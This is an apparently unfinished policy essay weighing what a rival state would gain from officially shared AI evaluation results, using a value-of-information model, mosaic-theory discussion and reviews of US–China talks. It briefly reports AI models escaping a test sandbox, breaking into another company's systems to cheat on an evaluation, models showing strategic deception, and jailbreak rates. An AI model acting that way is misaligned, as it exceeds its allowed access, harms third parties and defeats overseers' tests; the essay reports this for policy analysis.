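# What a Rival State Would Learn from Officially Shared AI Evaluation Results

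## What sharing would involve and how to measure what a rival learns

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A small number of companies build them, most of them American or Chinese. These companies and a few governments test whether the models could help somebody break into a power grid or make a biological weapon, or could do serious damage with nobody directing them. Other governments would like to see the results. During 2026 the United States and China opened official talks on the risks of AI, and by November the American side was talking about comparing methods for testing advanced models. A government that goes further and shares its actual results with a rival state reveals something to that rival. How much it reveals is hard to say in the abstract, because developers already publish a good deal of what they find.

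### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help with or carry out serious harm, such as cyberattacks, weapons development or copying itself without permission. It does not test whether the model behaves as its makers intended. Carter Musheno makes this distinction in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Musheno points out that a perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if the user is malicious.

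Musheno uses ladders and gates to explain what such a test should measure. A gate is the point at which a particular actor becomes able to cause a particular harm. A ladder is the money, expertise, materials, access and staff the actor can use to reach that point. A state laboratory already has much of what it needs and a lone amateur has almost none of it, so the same model can matter very differently to each. The evaluator wants to know which missing resources the model supplies and which the actor still lacks, such as centrifuges for someone who can ask a model about uranium enrichment.

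In a test like this, the evaluator typically chooses a harm and an actor, identifies the bottleneck that usually stops that actor, and builds a safe task to stand in for it, such as taking over a mock company network. The model then attempts the task, usually many times. If the budget allows, people attempt it too, some with the model's help and some with only the internet, to measure how much difference the model makes. The evaluator then reports a finding, which may be only a yes or no on whether the model crossed some threshold, or may include scores, transcripts and details of where the model failed.

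Elicitation is the prompts, tools, training and computing budget an evaluator uses to draw out a model's best performance. Musheno notes that results vary substantially with these choices, the time allowed and the user's skill, and that no safe test can fully reproduce a classified network or a real crisis. So a low score can mean a weak model or poor elicitation, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell which.

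An accurate finding can still mislead, as an example from biology shows. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a working laboratory found that using models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A government that received only the first result would probably be too worried.

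Developers do much of this testing themselves, and it can go wrong. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. According to the company's preliminary account, summarised by Musheno, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

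Independent groups and government evaluators also test models. The main government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. They publish some of their work. For example, UK AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. They also test some models before release. A government can therefore hold findings about unreleased models, which outsiders cannot use or test and about which the least has been published.

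### What developers already publish

When a developer releases a frontier model it normally publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, its safety tests and its safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting outside its authority). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, is a fair specimen. Its contents include:

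- a detailed assessment of capabilities, for a model strong in software engineering, reasoning over long documents and knowledge work such as financial analysis;
- tests of the safeguards, some of them new and harder than before;
- evaluations of the wellbeing of users;
- assessments of honesty, and of safety when the model acts on its own over many steps;
- a long assessment of alignment, that is, of whether the model behaves as intended.

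Anthropic also runs evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, these cover chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It regularly publishes such comparisons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, places that model no higher overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Anthropic also publishes some of the test conditions, including minor details. A few days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, it corrected one entry from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

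Developers usually don't disclose a model's parameter count, its training compute, or the details of its training data and methods. They also withhold test questions and transcripts that would serve as instructions for a weapon, and they say little about unreleased models. Musheno recommends a similar limit, asking developers to disclose enough about methods and limitations for an auditor to work with, but to publish nothing that enables misuse or exposes intellectual property to theft.

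The public record means everything a rival can learn without official sharing or espionage. It includes system cards, papers, public evaluations, press reports and the rival's own tests of released models. Once a model is on sale, a competent foreign laboratory can buy access and run its own evaluation without relying on the developer's claims.

Safeguards can limit what a rival is able to measure, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as a single model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic released both forms on 1 September. Fable 5.1, the one for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A rival with access only to Fable 5.1 would run into those safeguards in the fields it most wanted to measure.

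### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026, the US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who favoured such talks partly because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, a reminder that each side expects to learn more than the other.

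On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. The meeting led to a proposal for a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). A few days later China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the dialogue was part of the latest round of their economic and trade consultations. The officials who lead the AI talks therefore also negotiate tariffs.

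The leaders' summit in Washington followed within the week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the two governments' texts, which nearly match. Each announces a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council's text uses "AI" and says "in November 2026". Neither passage mentions evaluations. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

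These commitments have no enforcement or verification, according to a 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, a national security journal. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, like the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963, that make rivals a little more transparent to each other. Even a hotline for AI incidents would need details that nobody has published. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line.

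Official statements first mentioned testing on 10 November, when Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) has the fullest version of his remarks, in which he also describes the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), translated the phrase about testing into Chinese as an exchange of norms for testing large models. Both versions mention sharing ways to test models, but not test results.

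President Trump and President Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. Beijing's readout called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. The scope and operation of the incident mechanism were still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. Its absence suggests that the two governments are loose about putting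 such agreements in writing.

The follow-up session was due before the end of November, and the Taiwanese newspaper UDN gave the date as the 27th in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As late as 24 November, Gilad Abiri was proposing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By 4 December, no news report had surfaced confirming that the session took place or describing any exchange of findings between the two governments.

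So the sharing of findings remains hypothetical, and it differs from the exchange of methods that Bessent described. Exchanging methods means explaining how to test a model, including which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow, what tools to give the model and how to contain it. Such advice applies to any model, including the recipient's own. Sharing findings means reporting how a particular model performed on a test. For example, a British official would share a method by explaining how to build a mock network for cyber tests, and a finding by adding that a certain unreleased American model took over the network in six runs out of ten.

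Even with this boundary, a state's choice of tests reveals a little about what worries it. The incident channel may reveal more. A notice that a developer's agents had escaped a test environment through an unknown vulnerability and moved across another company's systems would serve as a safety warning, but it would also reveal in fair detail what those agents can do. Both governments announced the channel in their September statements, but it is still unclear how much a notice would have to contain.

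### Putting a number on what a rival learns

Marginal intelligence value is how much better a rival could decide with a shared finding than with the public record alone. The definition turns on decisions because knowledge can be new, secret and fascinating and still leave a government doing exactly what it would have done anyway. Decision theorists have a standard measure for this, the value of information. It is the expected result of the rival's best choice given the public record plus the finding, minus the expected result of its best choice given the public record alone:

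```
V = Σ_f P(f | R) · max_a E[u(a, s) | R, f]  −  max_a E[u(a, s) | R]
```

V is the marginal intelligence value, R is the public record, and f is a possible finding, such as "the model crossed the threshold" or "it did not". P(f | R) is the probability the rival would assign to f knowing only the public record. The letter a stands for an action the rival could take, and s for the true state of affairs, such as whether the capability is real. The function u(a, s) gives the rival's payoff from action a when the truth is s. E is the expected value, which averages over the possible truths, weighted by how likely the rival thinks each one is given whatever is to the right of the bar. "max_a" means that the rival picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and Σ_f sums over all possible findings.

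In a hypothetical example, a rival state suspects that a foreign model can break into the control systems of its ports. If the capability is real and the rival does nothing, the rival will lose 100. Repairs costing 20 would prevent the entire loss. Based on the public record, the rival estimates the probability that the capability is real as p.

Without the finding, the rival can pay 20 for repairs or do nothing and face an expected loss of 100p, where p is the probability that the capability is real. It takes the cheaper option, so its expected cost is min(20, 100p), and the two options break even at p = 0.2. With a perfectly reliable finding, it pays for repairs only if the capability is real, so its expected cost is 20p. The finding is worth the difference, min(20, 100p) − 20p.

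| p, from the public record | Best choice without the finding | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with it | Value of a perfect finding | Value of a finding that is right nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | repair | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | repair | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | either | 20 | 4 | 16 | 12.8 |
| 0.02 | do nothing | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |

If the rival already puts the probability of the threat at 0.95, it will repair its ports anyway. The finding helps only in the one case in twenty where the threat is not real, and it then saves 20, for an average saving of 1. At 0.02 the rival will do nothing, and the finding helps only in the one case in fifty where the threat is real, though it then saves 80. The finding is worth most at 0.2, where the rival has no reason to prefer repairing to doing nothing. In general, a finding is worth most when the public record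 leaves the rival close to changing its decision. The probability at which the decision changes depends on the cost of the response relative to the loss, and need not be near one half.

The last column assumes that the finding is right nine times in ten, rather than always, whether or not the capability is real. A rival at 0.95 who hears "not real" should still put the chance of a real threat at about 0.68, and should still repair. A rival at 0.02 who hears "real" rises only to about 0.16, below the 0.2 at which repairs become worthwhile. Both would act the same way whatever the finding was, so it is worth nothing to them. With these numbers, an imperfect finding has value only when p is between about 0.03 and 0.69, so it is also worth nothing to the rival at 0.7, who is just outside that range. Imperfect findings are the normal case, because results vary so much with elicitation and a rival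 may suspect the sender of lying.

Even a flawless finding has no value to the rival if it would not change the rival's behaviour. If the repairs cost 120, the rival would never buy them to avert a loss of 100, whatever the finding showed. The finding would also have no value to a state that has already decided to harden its ports regardless of what the foreign model can do.

The formula averages over findings whose content the rival doesn't yet know, so it suits a standing agreement to exchange whatever the tests turn up. It is less suited to a government deciding whether to share a particular result it has already read. If the government knows that the capability is real and that the rival thinks this very unlikely (p = 0.02), disclosure saves the rival 80, fifty times the average in the table. If the rival already puts the probability at 0.95, the same disclosure changes nothing. An official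 who used the average to decide which secrets to guard would therefore focus on those the rival is most unsure about, when the most valuable are those it doesn't suspect.

V also measures the rival's gain, which need not be the sender's loss. In the example, the rival fixes its ports, and the sender may not mind or may even prefer this. If the rival had instead used the finding to pick a target or redirect its own weapons research, V could have been the same, but the sender would feel very differently. Those who favour an exchange and those who fear one disagree mainly about how useful shared findings would be for purposes like these.

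Finally, p changes over time. A rival might put the probability of a capability at 0.2 in August, based on rumours about an unreleased model, and at 0.95 in October, after the developer has published a system card and the rival's own laboratories have tried the product. A perfect finding would be worth 16 in August and 1 in October. Much of what official sharing could give away may therefore be advance notice, the time between when the rival receives a finding and when the same information becomes public. This notice is valuable only if the rival can use it.

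## The main views on how much a rival would gain

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether a rival could do much with advance notice, and about most of the other things that determine what a shared finding is worth. Broadly, some of their arguments suggest that sharing would add little to the public record, others that it would add enough to matter, and others that the answer depends on when a government shares a finding and in how much detail. Almost all of these writers were discussing competing companies, friendly institutes or joint research rather than rival governments exchanging evaluation results, and an argument that works in one setting may fail in another.

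### The case that sharing adds little

Once a model is on sale, a rival can read its system card and run its own tests. Governments already test each other's models this way. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, cite US government research on the Chinese developer DeepSeek that required nothing from Beijing. Standard jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, and from comparable American models 8% of the time.

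Chinese laboratories also test models for a wide range of risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed institution, evaluated 18 language models across seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and signs that several would engage in strategic deception. Knight and Singer say these findings match the assessments of leading American developers. If laboratories in the two countries reach similar conclusions independently, the recipient would learn little new from an official finding about a released model.

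Even when a government withholds something, the secret may not last. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, argues that China's AI researchers are highly skilled, so sooner or later they will probably find most of the technical secrets that American researchers find. Secrecy would then only delay them. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives this argument some support. He points out that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power than their American counterparts, and thinks future breakthroughs in testing may just as well come from China.

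Sheehan doesn't expect either government to take the other's word about safety, and a rival would presumably distrust shared test results too. As the ports example showed, an imperfect finding may be worth nothing to a rival that is already fairly sure, and a finding that might be a deliberate lie is even less reliable.

No single author seems to hold this view in full, so it has to be assembled from arguments made for other purposes. RAND states the rediscovery argument only to answer it. Guest and Williams (2024) come closest to the claim about the public record in *Topics for track IIs*, a study of unofficial US–China dialogues between experts, known as track IIs. They judge that discussions confined to published research would presumably reveal very little extra, but they are much more worried about everything else.

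Wanting the two countries to talk does not commit someone to the view that a rival would gain little. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, propose exchanging the best ways to red-team a model, which means attacking it deliberately to find its faults. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular sharing of information and research on risk assessment. Both argue that talks would reduce risk, which could be true even if the talks also gave a good deal away. Knight and Singer also favour cooperation, but they advise each country not to reveal specific testing tactics that could help the other develop its own AI, so they appear to think a rival could gain something from what is shared.

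I think the case is strong for released models and much weaker for unreleased ones. The rediscovery argument fits methods better than findings. A good laboratory in Beijing may well reinvent an American training technique, but it can't work out independently that a certain unreleased American model took over a mock network in six runs out of ten. It can wait for the release, steal the information, or build a similar model and test that one. For unreleased models, the argument therefore depends on the wait being short.

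Washington would also usually learn less from an official Chinese finding about a released Chinese model than Beijing would learn from the equivalent American finding. Knight and Singer note that open-source models dominate China's AI industry, and anyone can download an open model and test it freely. American developers sell access to many of their best models from their own servers, with safeguards that limit what outsiders can test.

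### The case that sharing adds enough to matter

RAND responds to the rediscovery argument by suggesting that a delay may still be worthwhile. A technical lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. RAND doesn't estimate how long the lead would be or what a rival would do in the meantime.

RAND argues mainly that safety work is often dual use, meaning that the same work can make a model safer or more capable. For instance, a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks can also help to train that skill. RAND compares this with permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. It declined to share it with Pakistan,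 partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would feel safe enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND argues that China, similarly, might use AI in more dangerous places, including military systems, if it could control the technology better. It recommends that the United States keep talking to Chinese experts but prefer less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting.

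But RAND was discussing technical cooperation on safety in general, and much of its argument doesn't apply to sharing evaluation results. A recipient can learn from a cyber test score what a model can do, but not how to build one. The dual-use objection applies more strongly to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November than to an exchange of results.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is the better source on the results themselves. Written by people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, it supports more reporting by developers on the whole. But it also lists the hazards of reporting, two of which concern the results alone.

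A result can show a rival state that a new weapon is possible, which may lead it to start a weapons programme or expand its work on cyberattacks. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the atomic bomb in the 1940s. By one account, the most valuable secret about the bomb was that it could work. This is the case in which a rival had thought a capability very unlikely, and so gains far more than average from learning that it is real.

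The other hazard concerns competition. Scores on dangerous tasks tend to rise and fall with a model's general ability, so a competitor that sees them can estimate how good the whole model is. If it sees them before the model's release, it also learns what is coming. It may then rush out its own product, or discover that it is behind and spend less time on safety to catch up.

Shevlane and colleagues' first warning is about publishing results for everyone to read, and their second is about AI developers competing with each other. Neither situation is quite the same as one government sharing results with another in confidence. A state is also slower than a company to change course in response to a single score, though it may have more ways to act on one, such as redirecting an intelligence service or a weapons laboratory.

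Guest and Williams do discuss states. They use the term "unintended capabilities disclosure" for information about a country's dangerous AI capabilities that gets out against its government's wishes, and they describe three ways it could do harm:

- A rival could plan around a strength. If it learns that a country has excellent AI for cyber defence, it might invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in some other field.
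- A rival could aim at a weakness, such as unreliable AI in a power system.
- A rival that had been cautious because it was unsure what it faced might become bolder.

The last of these is easy to overlook because the finding may be reassuring. A government that reports a low score tells its rival that there is less to fear.

Guest and Williams also explain how much a rival might infer from very little. If a developer starts testing for a particular dangerous capability, others may conclude that its models are close to having it. If one country's delegates talk mostly about biological weapons, the other side may suspect they have seen something alarming in that field. Guest and Williams add that such inferences may be wrong. A wrong inference has no intelligence value to the rival but could still cause trouble for both countries.

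It is less clear that disclosure makes a race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of technology races with conflicting results. In the earlier one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more information about competitors increases the danger. In the later one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, more information increases the danger only when "decisiveness" is high, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. Shevlane and colleagues cite work by Emery-Xu and others to support their warning about competition, so the warning may hold only when decisiveness is high. Guest and Williams conclude that ordinary national security is a much firmer reason for caution than the effect on racing, which seems right to me.

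### The mosaic argument

Under the mosaic argument, a government might refuse to share a finding it accepts is harmless by itself, because a rival could combine it with other harmless items to form a revealing picture. American courts have used this argument for decades in disputes over government secrecy. According to a guide from the US Department of Justice, a federal appeals court adopted it for intelligence information in the 1980 case *Halperin v. CIA*. The guide also describes a later case about medical records, in which a court reasoned that revealing a single prescription could give someone who already knew a few things about a politician's health the one fact they lacked.

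The ports example shows that the argument is sound in principle. Suppose again that the rival thinks there is a 0.02 chance that the foreign model can break into its ports, that repairs are worthwhile if that chance is above 0.2, and that each finding is right nine times in ten. The rival now receives several independent findings in turn, each reporting that the capability is real.

| Findings so far, all "real" | Rival's probability that the capability is real | Rival's best choice | Could one more finding change that choice? |
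|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | do nothing | no |
| 1 | 0.16 | do nothing | yes |
| 2 | 0.62 | repair | yes |
| 3 | 0.94 | repair | no |

One finding alone is still worth nothing to this rival. A pair of findings is worth about 1.1, compared with 1.6 for a perfect finding, because the rival would make the repairs after two reports of "real". An official who judged each finding separately would value each at zero and approve both, giving the rival something of value.

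The table also shows that the argument has a limit. After three such findings, the rival is at 0.94, and a fourth can't change its decision. A rival that can read hundreds of pages of system cards already has many pieces of the mosaic. The next piece might complete the picture, or the picture might already be complete. The calculation also assumes that the findings are independent. Two tests that rely on the same poor elicitation will tend to make the same mistake, so the second adds much less than the table implies.

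David Pozen, then a law student, published the best-known criticism of the mosaic argument in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts* reported at the time that he considered the argument inherently and especially prone to abuse. Almost any fact could reveal something sensitive when combined with others. An official only has to show that a document might be dangerous in combination with something else, which may itself be secret, so the argument can justify withholding anything. A former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition similarly told Defense Media Network that the theory is so ambiguous that governments can use it to justify secrecy.

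*The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) distinguishes between two uses of the idea that small facts can add up. As a general claim, it is uncontroversial. But governments usually use it to argue for keeping a particular thing secret, and for that they need to show more. An official who objects on these grounds to sharing an AI evaluation finding should be able to say which other pieces the rival probably has, and which of its decisions the combination might change. If the official can't name even one such decision, the objection would apply equally well to harmless information.

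### The case that timing and detail decide

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, offers the most systematic version of the view that a rival's gain depends on what is shared and when. AISI stands for AI Safety Institute, the former name of both UK AISI and its American counterpart, now CAISI. Late in 2024 these two and others formed an international network whose members promised to share research, including results from their own evaluations, "as appropriate", and Thurnherr tried to work out what that should cover.

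Her method has two steps for any piece of information that would be useful to share. The institute asks whether the information might include a company's sensitive property, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. If both answers are no, the institute should share by default. If either is yes, it should not share with the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. The remaining cases are unclear, and it should decide those one at a time. This produces three tiers:

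| Tier | What Thurnherr puts in it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; software for running evaluations; definitions of an AI incident | share |
| "Gray Area" | results of pre-deployment tests, shared after deployment; results of later tests; detailed evaluation methods; early research; forecasts of capability | decide case by case |
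| "High Trust" | results of pre-deployment tests, shared before deployment; access to unreleased models; companies' reports of cyber incidents; proprietary details such as model weights | don't share with the network |

Thurnherr places the results of pre-deployment tests in the most restricted tier before the model is released and in the grey area afterwards. Before release, the concern is that a leak would help commercial competitors, damage the institute's relationship with the developer, and let geopolitical competitors threaten the country's technological advantage. After release these dangers shrink, and the main issue is how detailed the results are.

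Thurnherr was writing about a network of friendly institutes, where a rival would learn something only if it leaked. In an exchange between Washington and Beijing, the rival is the intended recipient. Anything too sensitive to share with friends before release is presumably too sensitive to share with a rival. Some items in the grey area, such as detailed methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities, would probably move to a more sensitive tier. The least sensitive items should mostly stay where they are, and at least one is already public, since UK AISI has made its evaluation software open source.

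Thurnherr acknowledges that the framework's categories are broad and that results on one subject may be much more sensitive than results on another. She expects it to need frequent revision as institutes and their powers change. The framework is better read as a way of sorting cases than as a set of answers.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers joint research between rivals rather than the exchange of evaluation results. It assesses four areas of work by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give somebody an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

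Verification and protocols look like the easier areas. Verification means checking a claim somebody has already made, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training a model. The checker can often confirm the claim without learning much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. Protocols are written statements of good practice, and sharing them is safe to the extent that they record what both sides already know.

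Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. Cooperation on evaluation may require a country to explain how to get the best performance from a model on a dangerous task, or what it knows about cyberattacks. A joint test may also give the rival privileged access to the model and to the system that runs the test. They think the risk is much lower for some tests, such as whether a model tends to produce false or biased content, than for tests of cyber skills, and they don't conclude that rivals should avoid cooperating on evaluations.

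Knight and Singer advise the two governments to share how they look for risks but not what they find. Sheehan suggests that if technical exchanges prove too risky, the talks could move to broader approaches to testing. RAND's position is similar to Knight and Singer's, but it regards the tests themselves as potentially dangerous, since a rival could train a model on them, while Knight and Singer mainly want to protect the results and the exact tactics. Both would allow a general conversation about how to organise testing but not a detailed one about how to make a model help with an attack. They differ over how much of a test's design a government can explain.

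Shevlane and colleagues also come close to this view. After describing the hazards, they suggest that developers tell each other when a model passes certain dangerous thresholds, set those thresholds high to avoid revealing detail, and wait until deployment to share more. This may well suit companies, but it is harder to reconcile with the paper's own comparison to the atomic bomb, in which the valuable secret was that a bomb was possible at all. A government that reported only that a model had passed a very high threshold would reveal no scores, methods or transcripts, but it would reveal that the capability was possible.

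The agreement among these writers is less impressive than it looks, because they are a fairly small group. Thurnherr and Singer, for instance, both co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues.

None of these works directly measures marginal intelligence value either. Thurnherr rates each kind of information with ticks and warning signs, and Bucknall and colleagues give their reasoned judgement. The closest to a measurement is Kimmel's poll in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on how feasible progress was and how much it would reduce serious risks. Kimmel didn't ask how much each topic would give away, and answers from thirteen people whom the author knew or met through referrals would have been weak evidence.

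A direct test would be fairly easy to design. One group of analysts could receive the public record on a model, and another the same record and an official finding, and both would then decide what their government should do. The difference between their decisions would be a rough measure of what the finding was worth. In a US court opinion, Judge Williams recalls a loose precedent, an FBI test of the mosaic theory called Operation Mosaic, which the bureau's director described in a 1982 article.

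### Where the views part

Without such a test, the disagreement depends on a few questions of fact, including how early the rival would learn the results and how long it would need to act on them. If a government evaluator gets a model a week before its release, almost everything it finds will soon be public, so the view that sharing adds little is nearly right even for unreleased models. If developers withhold their best models for half a year, RAND's figure of a few months becomes a real possibility. Three months' notice would help the rival patch software but not build a chip factory.

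It is also uncertain how much a rival can infer from a result. Shevlane and colleagues think that a score on a dangerous task is a fair guide to a model's overall ability. If so, a skilled reader might also be able to estimate how much computing power the developer used, or which methods. But scores also depend heavily on elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities, so several different models could produce the same score. The recipient can infer more from a score if the sender reports more of the test conditions.

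The view that a rival's gain depends on timing and detail assumes that a finding can be informative enough to help the recipient avoid an accident or prepare for an attack, yet too vague to be of much use for anything else. That seems plausible for a warning about a flaw in a test environment, but much less so for a new kind of weapon, where confirmation that it is possible may be most of what a rival would want.

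Finally, even if a government chooses its limit on disclosure well, the people in the room may exceed it. Guest and Williams describe participants who reveal too much on purpose, because they believe it will build trust, and others who do so by accident because the subject is hard to discuss otherwise. Officials reading from an approved text are less likely to do either, but they will face follow-up questions, and a refusal to answer can be informative. A rival can also learn from silence if it believes a government's promise to report every model that crosses a threshold, because each month without a report then implies that no model has crossed it.

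## What findings reveal about the pace of capability

When an American official tells a Chinese counterpart that a certain model can take over a company's network, the counterpart may gain up to three things: knowledge of the model's capability level, advance notice of it, and official confirmation of a claim already seen in a newspaper or system card. If the model has been on sale for months, the finding gives almost no advance notice but might still settle a doubt. If no outsider has heard of the model, the finding provides both the level and advance notice, but there is no earlier claim to confirm.

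### How well a rival can test a released model

American government evaluators have measured the capabilities of Chinese models, in addition to trying jailbreaks on DeepSeek's. In 2025 CAISI judged that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Later that year it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and ranked it below American models as old as GPT-5 on cyber and software tasks.

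The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published on 1 May gives a good idea of what a foreign government can do alone. V4 Pro is open-weight, meaning its parameters are public. CAISI ran it on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check the set-up. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

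To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))
```

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, which puts every model on one scale. It then plots the models by release date. The lag is how much earlier an American model of the same ability came out.

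By this method, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. The US government therefore corrected DeepSeek's claim by about six months without help from the Chinese government. An official Chinese finding could have added something only if Chinese evaluators had tested the model more thoroughly than CAISI did and Americans had believed them.

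Governments can also test quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. One test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The quick assessment was limited, because the way Moonshot was hosting the model let the evaluators run only some of their tests, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. Even so, if a Chinese official had shared the same results on release day, Washington would have had them only a week sooner.

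According to the Chinese site Huxiu, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese AI release, instead of a week.

A Chinese laboratory would find the same job harder because of the safeguards on American models. UK AISI and CAISI tested those models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. A foreign tester could not easily tell what a model is unable to do from what it refuses to do. Jailbreaks can help, but they are getting harder. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its newest flagship refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

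A rival can measure a released American model's ability in mathematics or programming about as well as anyone, but the rival's own tests give only a minimum estimate of the model's cyber capability. An official finding could raise that estimate even months after release.

A rival can't test an unreleased model, so it can't establish even a minimum for what the model can do. One of the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face has no public name, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders will probably never be able to test it. A government that held findings on it would be one of very few sources of information about its capabilities.

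### When the public learned about GPT-6 Astra

How much advance notice an exchange could give depends on how long a finding would otherwise stay private. The public dates are unusually clear for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026.

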